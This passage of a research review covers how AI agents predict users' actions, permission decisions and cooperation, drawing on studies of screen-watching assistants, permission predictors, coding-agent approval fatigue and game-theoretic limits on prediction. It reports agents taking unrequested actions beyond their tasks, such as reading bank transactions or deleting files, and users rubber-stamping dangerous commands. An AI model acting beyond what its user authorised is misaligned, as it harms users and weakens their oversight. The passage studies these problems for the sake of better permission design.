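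The test may also have favoured the inferred persona because of how sessions were used. The researchers describe holding sessions back when they predicted which product categories a user would shop for, but they don't mention doing so for next actions. If the persona was inferred from the same sessions it was used to predict, part of its lead came from already containing information about the answers. In the category test, where sessions were held back, the persona had the same F1 score (a measure that falls with both misses and false alarms) as a model that reasoned step by step over the raw records. Both scored 0.567, although the persona ranked the categories better.

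LongNAP's 17.1% and Opus 4.6's 25.69% can't be compared. LongNAP had to predict eight actions from anything a person might do on a phone, and a language model scored roughly right forecasts as correct. Opus 4.6 had to predict one action exactly, but it was given the page, and the task covered a single website and excluded scrolling.

### Differences between users and the value of history

Some people are much easier to predict than others. LongNAP's personal models scored between 0.30 and 0.46. One of the two users with the highest scores used the phone almost only to fill in online surveys, and Gemini scored 0.42 on this person without special training. Training helped far more with a user who looked at houses by day and switched between social media apps at night, raising the score from 0.24 to 0.39.

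A record of the past improves predictions on average. Shaikh and colleagues removed the search through earlier notes in a test with five users, and the average score fell from 0.38 to 0.32. Removing the search made almost no difference for two of the five. They did not test whether a longer record would have helped more.

In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) tracked the daily performance of Coco, a desktop agent that watches the screen and decides when to offer help, as its record grew. Ten people used it for a week, during which its average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. An agent would score 0.5 if its user accepted ten offers, rejected ten, and had to ask for help ten times when the agent hadn't offered it. Coco's true score is probably lower than the measured one, because users don't always ask when they want help. The rise reflects both Coco's growing history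 and what it learned from people's reactions to its offers. On a benchmark with simulated users, removing the accumulated history lowered the same model's F1 score from 0.483 to 0.388.

Much of what Coco learned was about timing. On one author's computer, it had learned by the second day that a visible "TODO" often meant that help was welcome. By the fifth day, it offered help while the author was filling in a "TODO" and stayed silent while the author scrolled through the document.

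### Acting only when confident

An assistant could make fewer mistakes by acting only on its most confident forecasts. For LongNAP, Shaikh and colleagues measured confidence by drawing 20 forecasts for the same moment and checking how similar they were. If nearly all 20 are that the user will open Slack, confidence is high. More confident forecasts were correct more often, with 25.9% rated good in the most confident tenth and 10.3% among low-confidence cases.

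Agreement between forecasts is not a calibrated probability that they are right. About three quarters of the most confident forecasts were wrong. The researchers also ranked confidence separately for each user, so the top tenth for an unpredictable person may contain weak forecasts.

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 forecasts a day with LongNAP's accuracy, and that each correct action saves the user 30 seconds while each wrong one takes 10 seconds to undo. If the assistant acts on every forecast, 171 are right and 829 are wrong, and the user loses about 53 minutes overall. If it acts only on the 100 most confident forecasts, 26 are right and 74 are wrong, and the user gains 40 seconds. Acting on fewer forecasts avoids 755 mistakes, but the user also misses 145 of the 171 helpful actions.

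Acting is worthwhile if the chance of being right times the benefit exceeds the chance of being wrong times the harm. If the assistant has a 26% chance of being right, the harm from a mistake must be less than about a third of the benefit from a correct action. Opening an app in the background would probably meet this condition, but deleting a folder would not. If a correct deletion saves the user a minute and a wrong one loses her eight hours of work, the assistant needs to be about 99.8% sure.

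Coco's errors do less harm because it starts with an offer, which the user can dismiss. About half of its offers on the simulated benchmark were still unwanted.

Acting on a correct forecast can also be a mistake. Shaikh and colleagues have released SleepWalk, a simple assistant that passes LongNAP's forecasts to an agent, which carries out the predicted actions. They point out that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want a model that helps them procrastinate.

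### The cost in personal data

LongNAP needed weeks of screenshots, including banking and private messages, to predict two minutes of phone use. Screenshots of messages also record the senders, who may not know about the study. Shaikh and colleagues had approval from Stanford's ethics board and kept the data on secure servers. They sent screenshots to Gemini for labelling through a private service that the university had approved for health data, and trained LongNAP on computers they managed. Each user had a separate store of notes.

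These notes are themselves sensitive because they summarise a person's habits in plain language. PowerNAP, a version of the system that learns continuously, discards each recorded action after training on it. But Shaikh and colleagues never reset its memory, so what the system has inferred from the recordings remains after they are deleted.

OPeRA's plug-in skipped login, account and checkout pages. A script then masked names, addresses and payment details, and the researchers checked the result by hand before publishing the data. The larger set of Amazon logs came only from people who had opted in, and a language model removed personal information from it.

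Coco avoids most of this exposure by running on the user's own machine, with a model small enough for a single consumer graphics card. During the week-long study, Shao and colleagues received only counts of helpful offers, unhelpful offers and requests for help. They could not see the participants' data, so they used an author's computer to examine what Coco had learned. They warn that the same observation could still be used for surveillance. They call for explicit consent that users can withdraw, and for controls that let people inspect, correct or reset what the agent has learned about them.

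## Predicting whether a person would approve

An agent that asks before every step soon becomes tiring. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they get from AI agents, and surveyed 115. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster. Another said there was no way to go through all the requests. But if the agent never asks, the user has no say until after it has acted. If the agent can predict her answer, it can go ahead with what she would almost certainly approve and ask about the rest.

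Phone apps have the same problem on a smaller scale. An app needs only a few kinds of data, such as location or contacts, and its developers know in advance which ones. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, point out that an agent works out during the task what data it needs. It may need a passport number for one request and a tax record for the next, so the user can't decide on every permission when she installs it.

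### Learning from a user's earlier permissions

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the US and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data in eight areas of life, from entertainment to finance. For each piece of data, they could choose to always share it, never share it, or share or withhold it this time and be asked again.

The answers depended heavily on the area. People chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment and 22.2% of those about finance. Many people were consistent within an area. About 85% of people either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment, compared with 32% to 44% in shopping, finance and travel.

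The researchers then built a predictor that combines two methods. In the first, a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini) receives the user's age range, education, gender, experience with AI, attitude to privacy and past decisions. The second is collaborative filtering, which many recommender systems use. It finds people who have made similar decisions and uses their answers to predict the user's missing ones. Its most confident predictions go into the language model's prompt as suggestions. Adding the less confident ones made the results worse.

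| Past decisions in the prompt | Accuracy | Share of refusals wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| From 1–4 requests | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| From 4–16 requests | 85.1% | 15.2% |

A handful of past decisions therefore raises accuracy by almost 11 points. Without any, the model is less accurate than a rule that always predicts approval, which would be right for the 5,244 of 7,563 test items (69.3%) that people allowed. That rule would have shared all 2,319 items that people refused to share, whereas the model with full history wrongly shared about 350 of them.

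Accuracy rises to 94.4% if the predictor decides only when it is confident, but that covers just 25.9% of requests. The user would still have to answer the other three quarters herself, and on those the predictor's accuracy works out at about 82%.

The test also left out every answer in which people asked to be consulted again. For data that the task needed, people chose "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7% of the time, so more than half of those answers were excluded. The 85.1% applies only to decisions that people were ready to settle permanently, and those they left open are probably harder to predict. The participants' real data was also not at stake.

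Accuracy varied widely between users, averaging 97.6% for the most predictable fifth and 69.7% for the least predictable fifth. It was 49.0% for one user, who shared freely for travel, health and smart-home tasks but tended to refuse in finance, shopping and social life, so decisions about one set of tasks were a poor guide to the other. Accuracy also fell where people disagreed with each other. It was 100% for fitness goals and 59.1% for payment details, where a mistake would matter more.

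### Permissions that depend on each other

To place an order, an agent also needs permission to fill the shopping cart and use the credit card. A system that predicts each permission separately might give the order a 55% chance of approval and the card a 45% chance. If it allows anything above 50%, it will permit the order but not the use of the card to pay for it.

Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, designed a model called PATH that rules out such contradictions. For each permission, a neural network estimates q, the chance that the user grants it if she has already granted everything it depends on. The final probability is

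p(permission) = q × the product of p for each permission it directly depends on

Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that a user would allow an agent to fill her cart and a 0.6 chance that she would allow it to use her card. If she allows both, there is a 0.8 chance that she would also allow it to place the order. The probability that she would allow the order is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.43. No factor is greater than 1, so she can never be more likely to allow the order than the use of her card. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent may fill the cart and use the card, but it must ask before ordering.

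Multiplying 0.9 by 0.6 assumes the two permissions are independent, but they may not be. If everyone who allows the card also allows the cart, 60% of people allow both, not 54%, and the order should get 0.48. Training can compensate by raising q, but then q is no longer the conditional probability it is meant to be.

Cui and colleagues tested PATH on the data from Wu and colleagues. They trained it on 150 participants and 500 fictional ones written by ChatGPT, then tested it on 51 other people. It received each person's background and attitudes but none of their past decisions. Its AUC was 0.677, about the same as the best rival's 0.678, and its F1 score was 0.406, compared with 0.360 for the next best. PATH and two of the rival methods made no contradictory predictions, while separate classifiers for each permission produced contradictions in 11.3% of predictions.

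These results are much weaker than those on artificial data. PATH reached an AUC of 0.90 on simulated users whose decisions followed the same kind of rule as the model, and 0.77 on users invented by ChatGPT. Real people's backgrounds seem to predict their permissions less well than backgrounds did in either simulation.

The 0.677 is not comparable with the 85.1% from Wu and colleagues, partly because the two tests define "yes" differently. Cui and colleagues counted only "always share" as a yes and grouped both "ask me" answers with "never". This suits an agent deciding whether it may act without asking, but it does not separate users who would agree if asked from those who would refuse.

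### Which proposals a user wants

A user may also reject a harmless action because it isn't useful to them. *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studied such choices with 19 computer science researchers, who spent five weeks using an AI system that writes reports on scientific literature. Before each report, the system proposed up to eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and the researcher ticked the ones they wanted, which produced 8,103 choices in total.

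The researchers scored predictions by macro-F1, which averages the F1 score for accepted actions and the F1 score for rejected ones. Users accepted 68% of the actions in the test, so a model that always predicts acceptance would have 68% accuracy but a macro-F1 of about 0.40. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Past choices by all users | 0.614 |
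| Five rules the user wrote | 0.603 |
| Five rules a model inferred from the user's choices | 0.631 |
| The user's own past choices | 0.683 |
| No model, random guesses | 0.497 |

GPT-5 did only moderately better than chance when given examples from all users. The user's own choices helped most. An equal number of examples drawn from all users gave only 0.600, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. Adding to the user's history research papers that reflected their interests lowered the score to 0.582. In the shopping studies, too, records of similar decisions were more useful than general descriptions of a person.

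Five months later, 18 of the researchers chose again for four of their old queries. Their new choices matched the old ones with a macro-F1 of 0.672, and GPT-5 scored 0.664 on the same queries. Consistency varied widely, with one user scoring 0.945 and another 0.434. Although the averages were close, GPT-5 still had room to improve on people with stable preferences, because it scored lower than their own repeated answers did. It scored higher than the repeated answers of inconsistent users.

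Some of the inconsistency had good reasons. One user first asked for definitions of fall detection because they suited the report's audience, but later rejected them for the same query because the intended reader was now the user, who already knew what a fall was. An AI can't get a user's unstated purpose from a record of past choices.

Balepur and colleagues also used the histories to propose new actions. Users accepted 85.7% of these, compared with 81.7% of actions based on the query alone and 74.1% of actions based on the users' own written rules. Even a modest ability to predict choices can therefore improve an agent's suggestions, and a wrong suggestion does the user little harm.

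### Why high accuracy can be worthless

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Always predicting approval would therefore be 97% accurate but would miss every refusal.

Suppose a predictor catches 24 of the 30 refusals but also stops 5% of the other 970 requests, or about 48.5 on average. It is right in 24 + 921.5 = 945.5 cases, so its accuracy is about 94.6%. Always predicting approval would be 97% accurate, but this predictor is more useful. If the agent asks the user whenever the predictor stops a request, she answers about 73 questions, compared with 1,000 if the agent always asked. Six unwanted actions go through, compared with 30 if it never asked. The predictor prevents 24 unwanted actions with about three questions each, so it is worth having if an unwanted action is worse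 for her than answering three questions.

Because refusals are rare, warnings are also less reliable. In the data from Wu and colleagues, people refused 31% of items, and about 72% of the items the predictor stopped were real refusals. If the predictor's error rates stayed the same but people refused only 3% of items, that share would fall to about 15%. The user would then approve most of the requests the predictor sent her, and could stop reading them as a result.

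Approval rates also vary within one product. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents before starting work, so always predicting approval would be 61% accurate for plans.

### The click, the judgement and the authorisation

A single approval can be understood as a click, a considered judgement, or an authorisation. Suppose a coding agent asks to delete old test outputs while the user is in a meeting, and she clicks "yes" without reading the request. If she had read it, her considered judgement would have been to refuse, because the folder holds the only copy of one result. What she has authorised depends on her instructions and her own rights. An instruction to free space may cover temporary files but not results, and if the folder belongs to a colleague, she may have no right to allow its deletion.

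Even when an action is authorised, the user may also want to make the decision herself. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives the example of booking an airport ride. Booking the ride she asked for requires the agent to spend money, but she may still want it to check with her before paying.

Permission logs record what people clicked but not how carefully they read the request. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people may be reluctant to admit this.

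Most requests are routine and deserve approval, so the 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic tested for carelessness more directly by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replacing one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% stopped it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic published the result to support making automated review the default. Still, the decline over a session fits what practitioners reported about themselves.

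A model that predicted these testers' clicks perfectly would approve 86% of the dangerous commands. More click data would not help, because clicks like these are poor evidence of what people want. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences.

People think harder about some approval decisions than others. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A developer who wants to predict considered judgements could give these decisions more weight than repeated routine approvals. Decisions about plans may also be useful, since users reject plans much more often. Reviews of finished work are another source of evidence, and 52.3% of respondents said they check the result once the agent is done.

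Refusals can also be ambiguous. A user who refuses to delete the test outputs may object to losing that folder, or she may object to deleting files to make space. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission systems let people distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. The environment also matters, since 82.2% of respondents said they are more likely to grant a request when the agent works in an isolated setting. A consistent person will therefore look erratic in a log that doesn't record the environment.

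Even people who decide carefully can be wrong about what a task needs. Wu and colleagues deliberately included requests for unnecessary data, and when participants wrongly believed the data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. A model trained on those answers would learn to overshare. To predict authorisation, a system has to compare the proposed action with the task and the user's instructions, and a history of clicks adds little.

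### Rules that people write in advance

If people could foresee their own decisions, they could write them down as rules and the agent would have less to predict. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent handled email and a trip to the airport. The agent took 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond the tasks, such as reading bank transactions to help with the travel budget.

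One group decided on every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the person. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
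| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval when asked about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve each action. It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with model review, but this difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

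The rules themselves caused little of the harm, because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision to them each time. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, the person had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The reason this group approved so much is less clear. Part of the difference arises because people with a "never" rule were not asked. That can't be the whole explanation, because counting everyone, 60% of unrequested actions went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action. People may have felt that their rules already protected them, although the study did not test this. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, which makes the comparison less reliable than a fully randomised one.

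Some of the approvals may have been sensible. Everyone in the group with rules who was asked about calling the airport to confirm the flight said yes. Yan counts the call as overreach because nobody had requested it, but some of those people may have been glad of it. The study measures protection against unauthorised actions, which are not always unwanted.

Yan also measured foresight more directly by asking participants, before the simulated day, how they would want the agent to handle two examples in each category. In the two groups without rules, later outcomes matched these preferences about 75% of the time, and writing rules did not reliably improve the match. People's statements were therefore an imperfect guide to their decisions even within a session of about 11 minutes. In *DRACULA*, too, the rules that users wrote for themselves predicted their choices less well than their past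 choices did.

A person may choose "ask" because she knows that her answer depends on the price or the recipient, which she can't see yet. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of respondents said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. An agent could treat "she would want to be asked" as an outcome to predict in its own right, but Wu and colleagues dropped such answers, and Cui and colleagues counted them as a no. Whether asking is worth the interruption depends on how unsure the agent is and how serious a mistake would be.

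## Predicting people who are responding to the system

A person who works directly with an AI system can say things to influence it and change what she does to suit how it behaves. For example, a user might tell her coding agent to clear the cache now and promise to review the other folders tonight. Her promise is evidence about what she will do, but she may also have made it to get the cache cleared, so the agent has to decide how much weight to give it.

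### Promises and past decisions

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, tested how language models treat statements like this. They used records of a game that 42 students at a Chinese university had played against AI agents. Each student played six rounds with each of five agents, for a total of 1,260 rounds. In each round, the student and the agent could talk before choosing to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got 2 points. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got nothing. If both defected, neither got anything. Defecting never lowered a player's score for that round, but it could make the other side less cooperative later. Students cooperated in 82.4% of first rounds and in 42.4% of last rounds, when there were no later rounds to affect.

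Eight open-weight language models (models that anyone can download) then forecast whether the students would cooperate or defect. Their AUC was 0.80 when given only both players' earlier decisions, 0.70 when given only the conversations, and 0.79 when given both. On this measure, adding the conversations to the earlier decisions did not detectably improve the forecasts.

Including a round's conversation changed which forecasts were right. The table compares forecasts made with and without that conversation, for the rounds in which students had said what they would do.

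| Rounds with a stated decision | Accuracy without the conversation | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Student kept their word (470) | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Student broke their word (176) | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| All (646) | 0.73 | 0.74 |

With the conversation, the models made about 90 more correct forecasts when students kept their word and about 84 fewer when they did not. Taking every statement at face value would give the right forecast in 470 of 646 rounds, or 73%, and the models with the conversation did about as well.

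The stated decisions were a poor guide because 96% of them were promises to cooperate, and students broke 27.6% of those promises. Almost half of all defections immediately followed such a promise. A sales agent that grants a discount because a customer has promised to buy would therefore tend to go wrong in the cases that cost its employer money.

In 53 rounds, students announced a choice they had not yet made in that game, such as promising to cooperate after always defecting. The models predicted a 13% chance that these students would keep their word when given only their past decisions, and a 69% chance when also given the conversation. The students kept their word 40% of the time. The announcements deserved some weight, but the models raised their forecasts by 56 percentage points, when a 27-point increase would have matched the students' behavior.

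Zhang, Ma and colleagues also took conversations in which the student had not stated a decision and added a sentence in which the student said they would cooperate or defect. Without the added sentence, the forecasts matched the student's real decision 75% of the time. With it, they matched 98% of the time when the sentence agreed with that decision and 8% when it didn't. On average, an added promise to cooperate moved the forecasts 1.34 times as much as a change in the student's previous decision did. In the students' real behaviour, a promise to cooperate had about a third of the weight of the previous decision.

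Giving the models a list of what each student had said and then done in earlier rounds of the game corrected most of the error. For the 53 unexpected announcements, the average forecast fell from 69% to 40%, which matched the students' behaviour. For students who had already broken their word, the forecast of cooperation fell from 60% to 40%, although they cooperated only 29% of the time. Transcripts of the earlier rounds lowered the two forecasts only to 60% and 49%, even though the prompt also contained the decisions. The models apparently made better use of the evidence when each promise was listed next to its outcome. A coding agent could keep a similar list of the reviews its user promised and whether she did them.

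### The same person with different agents

All five agents in the game ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and each had instructions to show one personality trait strongly. In the rounds used to test forecasts, students cooperated 70.6% of the time with the agreeable agent and 54.5% with the extraverted one. The forecasting models received each agent's words and decisions but predicted almost the same rate for both, 64.5% and 63.1%. The errors cancelled out across the five agents, so the average forecast was 0.1 percentage points too low. A developer who checked only that average would conclude the forecasts were well calibrated.

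Part of the difference may come from how the agents played, because the agreeable one cooperated in 89.3% of its rounds and the extraverted one in 72.2%. But this probably doesn't explain all of it, because the neurotic agent cooperated least, at 67.5%, and students still cooperated with it somewhat more often than with the extraverted agent. The rates over all the games were 65.1% and 56.0%, though that difference was not statistically significant.

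Students also cooperated more with agents whose main trait they shared. Their cooperation rose by 4.1 points for each standard deviation increase in their score on that trait, while the forecasts rose by 0.8 points. Adding the students' personality scores to the prompt closed only about a quarter of the gap.

A model of the operator may therefore need to be tested again whenever the system's manner changes. If an update makes a coding agent more abrupt, its user may approve fewer of its requests, and forecasts based on her earlier approvals will be too high.

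These results come from short games with little at stake, and the players were all students at one university. The forecasting models were fairly small, with 9 to 36 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model with time to reason might be better at discounting empty promises.

### Other evidence on what dialogue reveals

Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann tested a larger model, GPT-5, in *Large Language Models Can Predict Human Strategic Decisions*. The model and human forecasters read the same conversations between players of three laboratory games and predicted what the players would do. The human forecasters earned more for better forecasts. GPT-5 was consistently more accurate than they were, but almost all of its advantage came from predicting players who cooperated. Both the model and the people had trouble anticipating defection.

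A larger model therefore seems to have the same weakness, although the two studies differ too much to compare directly. Part of GPT-5's advantage could also come from predicting cooperation more readily, which raises accuracy wherever most players cooperate. The players met only once, so there was no history to check a promise against.

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) reports a large gain in accuracy from dialogue. In the study, 1,648 people talked to a chatbot, which first asked about an unrelated subject such as music and then presented one of six standard decision problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to predict each person's choice. The table shows its accuracy with three amounts of information. In the last two columns, the prompt also told the model to answer as a participant would.

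| Decision | Problem only | Demographics added | Demographics and dialogue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car or public transport | 34% | 47% | 63% |
| Investment | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Choice between two risky plans | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Restaurant | 47% | 48% | 48% |
| Budget allocation | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| College job | 61% | 56% | 53% |

Dialogue raised accuracy by 16 points on the transport problem and 14 points on the investment problem, with no gain on the other four. When Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' replies with random text, accuracy barely changed. They conclude that the model relied mainly on the structure of the conversation rather than on what people said.

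One possible explanation is that the extra context moved the model's answers towards the more popular choice for everyone. From the problem alone, GPT-4.1 picked the right means of transport only 34% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, so it could improve a great deal without learning to tell people apart.

The chatbot asked some participants easy yes/no questions, while others had to compare several artists' fees and ratings and remember the details. The harder conversation made people more sensitive to wording in two of the three problems that tested this. In the transport problem, some participants saw a message about the environment. After an easy conversation, the message had a weak effect, about as large as the difference between 50% and 61% of people choosing an option. After a hard conversation, the effect was about as large as the difference between 50% and 77%.

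GPT-4.1 did not reproduce this change. With a neutral prompt, its simulated participants reacted far more strongly to the message than people did, and slightly less strongly after the hard conversation. An agent that tires its user with questions may therefore change the decision it is trying to predict and fail to account for that change in its prediction.

### Agents that expect a partner like themselves

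In a shared task, an agent that misjudges its partner also chooses the wrong actions. Many successful game-playing agents learned by self-play, which means practising with copies of themselves. This teaches an agent what to do when its partner behaves as it would.

Expecting the other player to make the best move does little harm in a competitive game, because an opponent's mistake only helps the agent. When both players want the same result, a wrong expectation can hurt them both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that picks an option worth 8 points if its partner makes the best reply. The partner makes a different choice, and both get 1 point.

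Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it on a dish, as many times as they can before time runs out. The researchers recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and then trained an agent with that model as its partner. For comparison, they trained other agents with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents.

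The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with a simulated human. Sixty people then each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model earned significantly more points overall than either alternative. It scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the better alternative in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

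Those habits could be very specific. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and they kept colliding with a human partner until the human gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots, and would wait for the human to deliver soup from it while the human was filling the other.

An inaccurate model of the partner can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues built an agent that used the imitation model to plan its moves. It did well when the model matched its simulated partner exactly, but got stuck in loops with a slightly different partner. The imitation model was also poor in the two kitchens where training with it brought no clear advantage over self-play. Because the model never learned during a game, training with it gave the agent no practice with partners who adapted to it, as real people did.

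Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to cope with many different kitchens, because habits suited to one layout would no longer be enough. Jha and colleagues later found that this does help agents work with people, according to Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), who combined the approach with a variety of partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*.

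Their method first trains a group of self-play agents on randomly generated kitchens. It keeps early, middle and late versions of each, so that the group includes beginners as well as experts. The agents also develop different habits. When holding an onion below a pot, for example, some tended to walk on and others to use the pot. A new agent then practises with the whole group in many kitchens. It also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like a moment later, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's move. Without this prediction task, the agent worked less well with unfamiliar AI partners.

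In a test with 73 people and two kitchens, the new agent scored significantly higher than five earlier methods. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, although four of the five earlier methods had.

The agent learned all this from simulated partners, without recordings of people. But the five methods in the human test didn't include Carroll and colleagues' approach of training with an imitation of human players, so the result doesn't show that human data is unnecessary. Playing with people also remains harder than playing with other agents. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested another training method with 40 people, and scores were generally lower with human partners than with AI partners, partly because the people's experience of the game varied.

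### When both sides predict each other

People also form expectations about the system and act on them. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) describes an experiment with a number-guessing game. Each player picks a number, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. If everyone picks 60, the target is 40, but if everyone expects that and picks 40, the target falls to about 27. Players who carry this reasoning all the way through pick zero. More people chose zero against language models than against other people. Most said they expected the models to reason all the way to zero, and some expected them to be more cooperative. A record of how someone plays with colleagues may therefore be a poor guide to how she will play with an AI.

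When interests conflict, a player who recognises a pattern in the other's play can exploit it. The standard example is matching pennies. Two players, A and B, each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same moment. A wins a dollar from B if the coins match, and B wins a dollar from A if they don't. Suppose B shows heads 60% of the time. If A notices and always shows heads, A wins 60% of the rounds and gains an average of 20 cents a round. If B instead alternates between heads and tails, A can learn the pattern and win every round after that.

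B can avoid this only by choosing heads and tails with equal probability, independently of earlier rounds. A's average winnings are then zero whatever A does. If A does the same, the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Each player can correctly predict that the other has a 50% chance of showing heads, but not which side the coin will show.

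### Foster and Young's theorem

Even this limited kind of prediction can be impossible if the players don't know each other's preferences, as Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). In their example, the players play once a day for prizes instead of a dollar. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which player showed heads. Each player knows how much they like each prize but not how much the other player likes it.

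Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, starting with tails. A predicts tails for day eleven and so plays tails. But if B is also good at predicting, B foresees this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. If A foresees that, A switches to heads, and B's best reply becomes tails. No pair of definite choices lets both players predict correctly, because one of them would always want to change.

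The only escape is for the players to randomise, as they did when the prize was a dollar. A rational player randomises only if both options are worth exactly the same to her, since otherwise she would always take the better one. Suppose that B values winning the coke at 1 and the chips at 1.1, and that buying A either prize costs B 1. If p is the chance B gives to A playing heads, B is indifferent when

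−p + 1.1 × (1 − p) = p − (1 − p)

The left side is the value of playing heads and the right side is the value of playing tails. They are equal only when p = 21/41, or about 0.512. If B's forecast is 0.513, tails is slightly better, so B plays it for certain.

B forecasts A's play from B's initial beliefs and what both have played so far. After ten days, only finitely many histories are possible, so B could have made only finitely many forecasts. B's tastes can take any value in a continuous range, so the chance that they make B exactly indifferent at one of those forecasts is zero. The same holds for A. Neither therefore randomises, so on any given day at least one of them makes a bad prediction.

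This version of the argument, which Foster and Young trace to work by Jordan in 1993, assumes that players care only about today's result. Their theorem also covers players who plan ahead. It makes these assumptions:

- Two players play a game like matching pennies over and over, in which one's gain is almost exactly the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both to randomise over all their options.
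- Before the first round, chance changes each payoff by a small amount drawn from a continuous range, and each player learns only their own payoffs.
- Both are perfectly rational, and value future rounds less than present ones, though the discount can be small.
- They learn about each other only from the moves they observe.

For almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other. A player learns to predict if the average squared gap between their forecasts and the other player's real probabilities shrinks to zero, which allows for occasional bad forecasts. The result holds for every learning method and every set of initial beliefs.

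The proof is harder when players plan ahead, because patient players could follow complicated patterns that are predictable for a while. Foster and Young first suppose that both players learn to predict each other. Each can average about zero by tossing a fair coin, and their gains add up to about zero, so neither can expect to win much. If one player were almost certain to choose one option, the other would foresee it and win the next round, which contradicts this limit on winnings. Both must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row. That again requires exact indifference, and the payoffs that produce it have probability zero.

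### What the theorem leaves open

In ordinary cooperative work, predictions often support each other. Suppose a user and a coding agent want to avoid editing the same file. If she expects the agent to work on the documentation, she works on the tests, and if the agent expects her to work on the tests, it works on the documentation. Both predictions are right, and neither has a reason to change plans after working out what the other expects. Small uncertainties about either one's preferences don't change this.

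The theorem is more relevant to spot checks, where an inspector wants to look wherever the other side has cut corners, and the other side wants to cut corners wherever the inspector isn't looking. Foster and Young do extend their result to every game with a finite number of moves, if the uncertainty about payoffs follows a normal distribution. Because a normal distribution is unbounded, there is always some chance that the players' real interests conflict as they do in matching pennies. But they prove only that this chance is above zero, and it may be tiny for two people who clearly want the same thing.

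Two of the theorem's assumptions also fit people badly. Real people make mistakes, and the noisily rational choice model from the first section gives every option some probability even when one is better. A person who chooses this way randomises without being exactly indifferent, so the proof does not apply to her. The theorem also lets players learn only from moves, whereas people can tell each other what they intend. However, the students' broken promises show that such statements are least reliable when interests conflict.

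An outside observer may still be able to predict averages. Suppose each player in matching pennies counts how often the other has shown heads and plays the best reply to that frequency. In the long run, each shows heads about half the time. The observer could forecast that rate accurately, even though neither player can predict the other's next move.

### Beliefs that include the truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) identified a condition under which rational players learn to predict each other through observation. As Foster and Young summarise it, each player's initial beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", meaning they assign some probability, however small, to the strategy the other player is really using.

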